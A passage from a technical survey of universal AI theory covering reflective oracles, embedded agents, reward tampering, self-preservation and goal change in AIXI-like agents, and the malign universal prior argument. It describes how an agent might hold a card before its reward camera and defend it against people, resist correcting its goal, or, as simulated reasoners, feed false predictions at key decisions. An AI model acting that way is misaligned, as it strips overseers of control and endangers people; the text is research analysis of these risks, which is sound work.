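In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the tool for building such a set, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

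A game of matching pennies between two programs illustrates why it needs to randomize. Each program shows heads or tails. Program A wins if the coins match, and program B wins if they differ.

- A asks whether B shows heads with a probability above 1/2. It shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.
- B asks whether A shows heads with a probability above 1/2. It shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

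An oracle that always gave definite answers would contradict itself. If A showed heads, B would show tails, so A would show tails too, and starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. A also can't show heads with any probability other than 1/2. If the probability were higher, B would always show tails, so A would never show heads, and a lower probability fails in the same way. The oracle must therefore answer each question yes with probability 1/2. Both programs then show heads half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium of this game.

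A program can also use the oracle to measure another program's probabilities. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs and assigns 1 a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It reassigns the probability of running forever for every program, so the completed hypotheses are ordinary probability distributions.

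In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for the large class of policies that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. This class includes every computable policy and a best reply to any environment whose probabilities can be estimated using the oracle.

Finding a best reply requires dealing with ties, which were one obstacle to approximating AIXI. Suppose Safe is worth 0.60 and Try 0.64. The agent constructs a program that outputs "Safe" with probability

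½ · (0.60 − 0.64 + 1) = 0.48,

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The answer is no, so it chooses Try. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle might answer at random, but either action would then be optimal.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so every policy in the class can be limit-computable too. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has proved as good a result for exact AIXI. They think researchers may have underrated AIXI with a reflective oracle as an approach to embedded agents, although it still assumes unlimited computation.

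### What convergence to equilibrium requires

The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know the game. In Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, the players know the game and simply maximize expected reward. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, it did not correctly state or fully solve that problem. They supply the missing proof by constructing a mixture of all the policies in the class and showing that the mixture also belongs to the class. A player can use this mixture to predict any opponent in the class, and the player's best reply is also in the class.

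The guarantees differ between known and unknown games.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What players know | Their own rewards and everyone's past actions | Only their own actions and percepts |
| How they choose | Maximize expected reward | Use an asymptotically optimal policy, such as Thompson sampling |
| Result | Play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium | The probability that each policy is nearly a best reply goes to 1 |

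In the unknown game, players need not know that other players exist. Maximizing expected reward is no longer enough, because beliefs like the dogmatic prior can stop a player from ever testing a policy other than its current one. Thompson sampling also requires the prior weights to add up to exactly 1, since otherwise the agent might fail to draw an environment.

Convergence does not imply a good outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs above and geometric discounting, permanent cooperation enforced by grim triggers is also a Nash equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/2. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach.

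These results don't contradict John Nachbar's proof, one of the earlier proofs that no class of strategies can work, because the oracle class violates one of its assumptions. Nachbar assumes, roughly, that for every randomizing policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives at least some fixed probability. But the oracle class contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each of them at some step takes an action that this policy never takes.

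Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that tiny random changes to the payoffs almost surely prevent players from learning to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same value, and a random change would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

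This reply makes the result look fragile, because the oracle both answers the players' questions and coordinates their beliefs. Many reflective oracles exist, and all players must use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people. They suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

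Reflective oracles also help with joint AIXI. If the mixture over actions and percepts covers all programs that can consult the oracle, the mixture can include the agent itself, and ordinary convergence theorems apply. Wyeth proposes an agent of this kind that chooses only its next action and uses the mixture to predict its own later actions. In the radiation example, the agent could learn that it usually rams the wall when it is in the contaminated room, and so avoid entering that room.

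Such an agent may distrust itself without good reason. Wyeth imagines an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will swim once it is in the water, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. Self-AIXI has the same weakness. Wyeth published a proof that enough initial trust in itself makes the agent nearly optimal, but he has since found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

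Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of self-predicting agents for games. They call the combination of an agent's policy π and its environment ν a *universe*, λ. Their embedded Bayesian agents have a prior over universes and update it on their own actions and percepts. An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximizes expected reward when the agent uses these updated beliefs to predict each percept.

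An agent's action can now tell it something about other agents. Suppose it believes that it and its opponent run either the same cooperative program or the same uncooperative one, with equal probability. Cooperating is then evidence that both run the cooperative program. Meulemans and colleagues measure such a link by

S(λ) = log₂( w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ),

where w(λ) is the prior weight of the universe, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. In the example, all three weights are 1/2, so S is 1 bit. If S is zero for every universe, the agent's own actions tell it nothing about the environment, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

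A universal prior over universes always contains such links on average, because a second copy of a program adds little to the length of a description. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and separate mixtures for policy and environment still agree up to a constant factor. They therefore differ only in their prior weights. Data can correct this difference along the path the agent actually takes, but an agent that plays a game only once has no such data.

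### Embedded equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and nothing it experiences contradicts those beliefs. An *embedded equilibrium* is the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium and uses the actual similarities between the agents and a shared method for working out what would happen if one of them acted differently.

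Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents in repeated games converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if each agent's mixture meets two conditions. It must give every finite history a positive probability, and it must satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for the whole universe, including the agent's own policy. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions. They satisfy the grain-of-truth condition with an extension of reflective oracles. They also prove that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes whose agents use that same predictor.

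Embedded agents can cooperate even when mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. This is the case in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. But an agent that knows it is facing an exact copy of itself can reason that both will make the same choice. With the payoffs above, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

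The copy need not be exact. Suppose the other player acts as the agent does with probability p, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, because the agent gets nothing if the other player defects. Defecting earns 1, because the other player defects in either case. Cooperating is therefore better if p is greater than 1/3. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use (3, 2, 1 and 0), p has to exceed 1/2. The threshold also depends on what the other player does when it doesn't act as the agent does. If it does the opposite instead of always defecting, defecting earns the agent p + 5(1 − p) on average, and with the original payoffs cooperating is better only if p is above 5/7.

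Experience may never correct a wrong estimate of p. An agent that always defects never sees what would have happened if it had cooperated, so it never tests its belief that the other agent would still have defected. The convergence theorem therefore allows cooperation but does not ensure it.

The main objection is that the agent treats its own action as evidence about something it cannot influence. Within each universe, the players choose independently once the history is fixed. Their choices seem connected only because the agent does not know which universe it is in. A causal decision theorist would say that cooperating is evidence that the other player will cooperate but does not change that player's choice, and that defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

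This reasoning can go wrong in the earlier example of left and right, because going left is evidence of high rewards but does not cause them. If going left also costs a small fee, an agent that treats its action as evidence will pay the fee for nothing, while AIXI will not.

The case for cooperating is stronger with an exact copy. An agent that held the copy's choice fixed while varying its own would have to suppose that one program can give two different answers to the same question. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarities between agents are common, since AI systems may come from the same base model and organisms share genes. They also prefer the evidential approach because it makes cooperation possible and matches how current AI models predict sequences, but neither reason shows that an action should count as evidence.

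Their formula treats the copy and the fee alike because it uses every correlation in the prior, whatever its source. Functional decision theory is meant to count only the connections that run through a shared decision procedure. Meulemans and colleagues leave this theory aside because it is hard to formalize in their setting.

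## Reward, death and other goals

AIXI maximizes the number it receives as its reward, whatever its designers meant that number to measure. If its actions can influence the signal directly, it may get more reward that way than by doing its task. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users therefore could not use that channel to train it.

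### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which the agent programs and which can change its observations and rewards before they reach it. What the agent maximizes determines whether the box is useful to it.

- A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent, which judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, sets the box to show that it has.
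- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It sets the box to show the same thing forever.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box already gets the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. They conclude that the agent behaves as if its only task were to survive.

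### Testing and protecting the signal

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents would discover such opportunities on their own. Cohen explains their thought experiment in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward.

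The agent can explain its rewards as the number on the box or as the number in front of the camera. Both explanations fit all the data as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera.

Suppose the agent's normal work keeps the box at 0.6, and a step spent on the test lowers it to 0.5. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a weight of 5 percent, the test lowers its expected reward in that step by 0.95 · 0.1 − 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.075. But the test adds 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.02 to the expected reward of every later step, because the agent will leave the card in place if the test succeeds. Four later steps make up for the loss, or 24 if the weight is 1 percent.

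The test will succeed because the agent's input comes from the camera. Cohen points out that sending economic data over the internet instead would make no difference, since some physical system always has to carry the number to the agent.

The agent then has a reason to protect the card. Suppose it discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone removes the card and ends all reward. The agent's value is 0.91. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 raises the value to 0.99. Each further reduction adds less, but the agent has no other use for energy and materials, so it competes with people for them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent.

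The argument has six premises, and AIXI meets some of them by definition.

| Premise | AIXI | Systems that people build |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers both hypotheses | True, because both are computable | Requires roughly human ability to form hypotheses |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of a test and acts on the result | True, relative to its prior | Requires an agent that plans under uncertainty |
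| It has no strong initial bias towards the box | Depends on the reference machine | Depends on the design and training |
| The test is cheap | Depends on the environment | Designers may be able to make it costly |
| Some available plan would secure the signal | Depends on the environment | More likely the more the agent can do |
| The agent can defeat people who try to stop it | Likely, if its model is good and winning is possible | Depends on how capable it is |

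Even AIXI might never run the test. If its prior gives enough weight to an environment in which touching the camera ends all reward, it will leave the camera alone, just as it can keep choosing Safe forever. But this requires a prior that happens to penalize the right actions, and AIXI would still tamper in any way the prior does not penalize.

The main objection for trained neural networks, which the hosts of Hear This Idea raise with Cohen, is that they may not pursue reward. Training uses rewards to adjust a network's weights, but the trained network need not predict rewards or choose actions based on them. It might pursue the number on the box, or follow habits that earned reward during training. The objection is a good reason not to treat every trained network as a small AIXI. However, it does not show that the network has the goal its designers wanted, and it is weaker against systems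 that explicitly predict reward and plan far ahead to maximize it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the danger as an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in the reward. One remedy is to make outside power useless to the agent. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the agent works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. Nothing that happens outside the room can then affect that reward. The agent has to learn this, and the proof that it does so relies on an assumption about how much memory the rival hypotheses need. In the long run, the agent earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor would. The design depends on the room staying sealed and does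 not suit tasks that require acting outside it.

### Does AIXI seek power for its own sake?

In the camera example, power is only a means to reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims that universal agents also seek power directly. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. An agent that can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all have the same result has none.

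Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behavior, and add a penalty for any difference between its predicted policy and the optimal one. They show that this penalty also appears, with a minus sign, in a standard approximation of empowerment. The penalty falls to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment.

The conclusion does not follow. Removing the penalty makes the approximation accurate, but it does not lead the agent to situations where it has more control. For example, suppose one door leads to a room where every action has the same result and earns 1 per step. Another leads to a room with eight different outcomes that each earn 0.9. If AIXI knows this, it will choose the first room and give up 3 bits of empowerment. The paper also relies on the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality, which Kim and Lee dispute. These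 objections do not affect the argument that control is often useful for getting reward.

### Death as lost probability

AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy chooses actions only in response to percepts, so an agent that stops receiving percepts can no longer act. If the probabilities after some action add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3 percent chance of dying at that step.

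Every policy provably has the same value as it would have if the missing probability led to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of 0, although nobody chose that value. This makes death the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0.

An example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, makes it possible to calculate the effect. A cautious action earns 1. A perilous action earns 2, but half the time the environment stops before the reward arrives. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the cautious action is worth 1. An agent that always chooses the perilous action survives the first step with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and so on, so its value is

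2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

The agent prefers caution. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the actions earn −2 and −1. Caution is then worth −2 and peril −1/3, so the agent prefers peril, even though it risks death.

Such a shift would not matter in an environment that never stops, but here an agent that dies avoids the later subtractions. The shift can matter even when the rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.75 leaves rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, which makes peril worth 0.42 and caution 0.25.

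Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that it is hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

### Why survivors think they are safe

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but all of its experience is of surviving. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky environment, in which it has a 1 percent chance of dying at each step, and a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. The risky environment's weight falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after 100 steps, and to about 1 in 23,000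 after 1,000 steps. If the risky environment is the true one, the agent underestimates its risk more the longer it survives.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk. Only its own death could be evidence that the environment is risky, and AIXI cannot learn from dying.

This does not necessarily make AIXI believe it is immortal. Suppose jumping off a cliff is fatal in one environment and harmless in another. If AIXI never jumps, both environments predict its experience equally well, and it can keep believing that a jump would kill it. It becomes confident of surviving a risk only after repeatedly taking that risk and surviving.

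### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program in the mixture may stop making predictions simply because it is a poor model. They suggest treating the lost probability as ignorance about what comes next.

In the earlier example with the program that prints two ones and stops, the mixture assigned 41/65 to a 1 and 8/65 to a 0, and left 16/65 unassigned. If the unassigned 16/65 represents ignorance, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 41/65 to 57/65. An agent then has a set of probability distributions and needs a rule for making decisions with them.

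Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way to calculate expected values when probabilities do not add up. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to outcomes with a utility of at least b. This equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If a 1 is worth 1 and a 0 is worth nothing, the integral is 41/65.

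If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation after a program stops is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same value as death. Otherwise the two interpretations can give different results. The table applies both interpretations to the perilous environment, assuming that no reward can be lower than the cautious reward.

| Rewards (cautious, perilous) | Value of caution | Value of peril if the loss is death | Value of peril if the loss is ignorance |
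|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.25, 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting a constant no longer changes the ranking, so the suicidal switch disappears. However, the agent now always chooses peril, because the worst case it considers after the environment stops is receiving the cautious reward forever. If a reward of 0 were also possible, peril in the first row would be worth 0.67 again, so the choice could depend on a reward that no action ever produces.

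An advantage of the Choquet integral is that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, it can also approximate the resulting values from below. This is not true in general if the loss is interpreted as death and rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter note that this advantage does not directly improve the existing results on approximating AIXI. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

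### Goals written in advance

Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals other than reward, so that it can maximize any continuous utility function of its history. Continuity means, roughly, that events far in the future have little effect on utility. This requirement excludes goals for which no best policy exists, such as collecting a prize that grows the longer the agent waits.

Designers can then write down the goal without sending the agent a reward. But a utility function that depends on observations is still vulnerable to the delusion box. For example, if the goal is for the camera to show a clean room, the agent can meet it by putting a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera.

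Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent infers from its history what the environment is like, including parts it cannot see, and then applies the utility function to that model. An agent that values a clean room would gain nothing by holding a photograph of a clean room up to its camera, because the photograph would not make the room in its model any cleaner.

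This works only if the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, such as drying its hair with a pistol. That is fair, but even if the model is accurate, designers have to write the utility function before they know how the model will represent a room, and the programs in AIXI's mixture have no labels to show which part represents it.

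### Goals learned from evidence

Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent could learn its goal. His value learners assign probabilities to many possible utility functions, update those probabilities based on what they observe, and maximize expected utility. The designers supply the initial probabilities and a rule for what counts as evidence.

A carelessly chosen rule gives the agent a reason to influence the evidence. Suppose a person is equally likely to want a tidy house or a blank wall. The agent can achieve the first only halfway, for a utility of 0.5, and the second fully, for a utility of 1. If the agent learns what the person wants without influencing them, its expected utility is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75. If it pressures the person into asking for a blank wall and the rule counts this as evidence, its expected utility is 1.

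In value reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent still receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about the true utility function. Suppose the agent thinks a room's condition is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to its owner. An agent that trusted every reward would hold up the card that reads "1" and conclude that the room was worth 1. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if the rewards the agent predicts agree with its beliefs about utility. Those beliefs imply a reward of 1 half the time, but the agent predicts a reward of 1 every time if it holds up the card, so the rule forbids that action.

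An agent restricted in this way provably has no incentive to corrupt its rewards. It still needs initial probabilities for the utility functions and a description of the states they apply to. The restriction also works only if the agent foresees the corruption. If someone else has secretly altered the camera, the agent may learn the wrong goal.

### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its goal with an easier one. Everitt and others showed in 2016 that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 0.6 per step by working and could switch to a utility function that always returns 1.

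If the agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time, switching is worth 1, so it switches. If it uses its current function and foresees that it would stop working after the switch, switching is worth 0, so it keeps its goal. If it uses its current function but assumes that the switch would not affect its behavior, it is indifferent and might switch by accident.

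In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend judging plans by the current reward function. Their example is an agent that should collect diamonds but can change its reward function to count rocks as well. With one diamond and ten rocks in reach, the change would raise its future rewards from 1 to 11. But the current function gives rocks no value, so an agent that judges plans by it has no reason to make the change.

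The designers still choose the goal, and if they make a mistake, an agent that foresees the effects of a correction has a reason to resist it. The method also protects only the function, not its inputs, so an agent whose current function rewards whatever the camera shows would still hold up the card.

### Imitation

An imitator takes its goal from someone else's behavior. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed one in 2021 that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, the imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining 0.1. It asks less often as it learns, and outcomes that would be very unlikely with the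 demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the imitator. However, the demonstrator has to be available, and the method gives no reason to expect the imitator to outperform the demonstrator.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a universal agent on the same principle. Its mixture covers programs that generate whole histories, including the agent's actions. The agent draws one program according to the current weights and takes the action that program generates. Like AIXI, it updates the weights only on the world's responses.

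In the earlier example, the agent goes left and every reward is 1 under one hypothesis, while under the other it goes right and every reward is 0. AIXI was indifferent between the two actions. Ortega's agent starts by going left or right with equal probability. If the first reward is 0, it drops the first hypothesis and goes right from then on, because it follows the hypothesis that predicted the data, even if that hypothesis predicts no reward.

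Ortega compares the agent's actions with what the world would have produced in its place, such as the answer a teacher would have given. If the world sometimes reveals such answers and sometimes leaves the agent to produce them, the total divergence between the agent and any computable target is finite. For a deterministic target, the expected number of mistakes is also finite. As with Solomonoff induction, the bound does not determine when the last mistake will occur.

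The guarantee concerns how closely the agent follows its teachers, whether or not they behave well. If they hold cards up to cameras, the agent will learn to do the same. Ortega shows that the agent can learn any computable behavior, including reward maximization.

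## The argument that the universal prior is malign

AIXI and Solomonoff induction base their predictions on a mixture of all programs, and some of these programs may contain minds with goals of their own. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that such minds could use the universal prior to influence whoever relies on it, and that the prior may therefore be "malign". The debate since then has mostly taken place in forum posts and comments, and the argument remains informal.

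### From short programs to false predictions

The fullest exposition is by Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument has six steps.

1. The universal prior weights programs by their length, however long they take to run. A short program can simulate a whole universe and still have a large weight.
2. Some simulated universes contain life, and some of that life evolves into reasoners who pursue goals and gradually gain control of their universe.
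3. Each program also has a rule for turning the simulation into output, such as printing the state of one location at regular intervals. Reasoners who discover that their physics is simple can work out which locations a short rule would pick, and then control what happens there.
4. The reasoners may care about other universes. If someone in one of these uses the universal prior to make an important decision, the reasoners' output can affect it.
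5. They work out what data that person will see and output the same data. Their program then predicts as well as an honest model of the person's world, so it keeps its weight.
6. When the important decision comes, they output something false that leads the person to act as they wish.

For example, the person might use the prior to decide which program to run next, and the reasoners might get them to run one that serves the reasoners' goals.

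Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then deviates need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well. The program contains only physical laws and an output rule, and the deviation results from the reasoners' decisions.

He uses an imaginary version of Python to show how the shortest program can be an indirect one. In this version, programmers have to type every character of code ten times, except for text in quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so nearly every short program in the new language would use exec to run ordinary Python, and would lose any safety features the new language had added. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might work indirectly, by describing another universe.

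### Comparing the hypotheses in bits

A hypothesis that models our universe directly has to describe the laws of physics and then locate the sensor, such as a camera, whose readings the forecaster receives. Locating the sensor can take many bits, because the laws of physics don't refer to cameras.

The reasoners' program has to describe their universe and an output channel they control. The reasoners also have to choose whose data to imitate. If they choose one of N sensors at random, each sensor gets 1/N of their program's weight, which is equivalent to making the program log₂ N bits longer.

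| Cost in bits | Honest hypothesis | Reasoners who aim at important decisions | Reasoners who do not aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Finding the sensor or channel | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Choosing our sensor to imitate | – | 50 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 550 | 1,300 |

In the middle column, the reasoners imitate only the 2^50 sensors that feed important decisions, and their program starts with 2^250 times the weight of the honest hypothesis. In the last column, they imitate every sensor in proportion to its prior weight. Their program then needs the same 800 bits as the honest hypothesis to specify our sensor, plus 500 bits for their own universe and channel. Imitating only the important sensors saves 750 bits, and their program outweighs the honest hypothesis only because this saving is larger than the extra 500 bits.

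Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the reasoners' universe, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules in the most favorable programming language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the output rule. To be cautious, he uses a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody knows whether any pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

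His estimates of the saving are much smaller. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, fewer than even his lowest estimate of the extra bits needed.

However, these estimates leave out the saving on location. Picking out one cubic meter of the observable universe by its coordinates takes about 268 bits. If only a thousand cubic meters contain sensors that feed important decisions, reasoners who aim at those need only about 10 bits to pick one out. Saving about 258 bits could be enough for the malign hypotheses to outweigh the honest hypothesis, unless the honest hypothesis can locate the sensor in fewer bits than its coordinates take.

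### A harmless program with the same saving

Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, argues that a shorter program could search possible worlds for data that matter to important decisions and imitate those data, without any reasoners who might later deviate. It would save as many bits by targeting such data as the reasoners would. In the comments on his post, Cohen gave rough estimates of the bits required.

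| Component | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the reasoners | 96, later 81 | |
| Harmless program that aims directly | 30 | 18–100 |

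With the revised figure, the harmless program has 2^51 times the weight of the reasoners' program, or about two quadrillion times.

Christiano, who took part in the discussion, thinks the first three rows of the comparison should be replaced with a program that searches possible worlds for signals that reasoners have built to be found. He expects such signals to be easier to specify than important decisions, since the reasoners can make them as conspicuous as they like. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

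If the search for signals takes 15 fewer bits, or 15 in all, the reasoners' total is 35 bits against 30. Christiano adds that such a search would largely avoid the fourth component of the total, because it would mostly find reasoners who already want to influence the prior. The total could then fall to about 20, and the reasoners would win. These numbers are all guesses, and changing them within the stated ranges reverses the result.

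### What the reasoners can know about their output

Cohen's other main objection is that the reasoners cannot see their program's output. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints a 0. However intelligent the reasoners are, they cannot find out which machine they are in, because nothing inside the simulation depends on the output.

Christiano replies that the same is true of the honest hypothesis, which also needs a rule for turning a camera's readings into bits. If half of all such rules swap 0 and 1, both hypotheses lose one bit. The reasoners also do not need to know which rule applies, because they can encode their message in many ways at once, for instance in extremely high-energy events or in patterns of star-sized objects. Programs that decode the message wrongly will fail to match the data and lose their weight, leaving those that decode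 it correctly. The comparison depends on whether short output rules are more likely to pick out something the reasoners control than an ordinary camera on Earth. Christiano thinks they are, by a huge margin, because the reasoners, unlike the camera's makers, design their signals to be easy to read.

Cohen points out that most simple programs would start printing long before life evolved, so the reasoners could not control the first part of the output. But the honest hypothesis also has to delay its output until someone builds the camera, and a short program can specify a very long delay.

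The reasoners also have to guess which reference machine the forecaster uses. In Christiano's version, they discover that their physics is a very small Turing machine, perhaps one with 22 states. They simulate the histories of many civilizations and find that one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. They then concentrate on those civilizations, because such a prior gives their own universe a large weight.

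The conclusion does not hold on every machine, though. The machine V from the earlier section on reference machines predicts with a chosen distribution q unless its program begins with k zeros. If q is the honest hypothesis and k is 1,000, all other hypotheses together start with a weight of only 2^(−1000). But someone who could build this machine would already know the honest hypothesis and would not need the universal prior.

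### Can they simulate someone who uses an incomputable prior?

The reasoners live in a computable universe, so they cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asks what they are supposed to be simulating instead. If it is someone who uses a computable approximation, two problems arise.

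The reasoners can influence the approximation only if it includes their own program. A simulation of the forecaster would then contain a slower simulation of the reasoners. By the time they saw the forecaster read their output, they would be long past the corresponding moment in their own history.

The other problem is that people who want answers in reasonable time choose approximations that favor fast programs. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years would have little weight in such an approximation. According to nostalgebraist, the reasoners therefore cannot influence the practical approximations whose use they can predict. They can influence the universal prior itself, but they cannot predict how anyone will use it.

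One reply is that the reasoners could use general knowledge about the forecaster's world instead of a full simulation. It compares them to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the government or the other experts. nostalgebraist answers that small errors might not stay small. The reasoners' approximation contains other reasoners with cruder approximations, which contain still cruder ones, and nobody knows whether this series converges.

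A reflective oracle would let the reasoners and the forecaster refer to each other without this regress. But another commenter suspects that the reasoners could then send only noise, as in matching pennies, where the oracle has to answer at random. This would happen if the reasoners tried to contradict the oracle's predictions. In other situations there may be several consistent answers, some of which could carry a message. Deciding between these views would require a formal model, which the participants agree they lack.

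The objection applies less to step 5 than to step 6. Data that a camera recorded before anyone used the universal prior do not depend on the prior, so the reasoners can obtain them by simulating our universe. They need to know the forecaster's response only when they try to manipulate the forecaster.

### Would they try?

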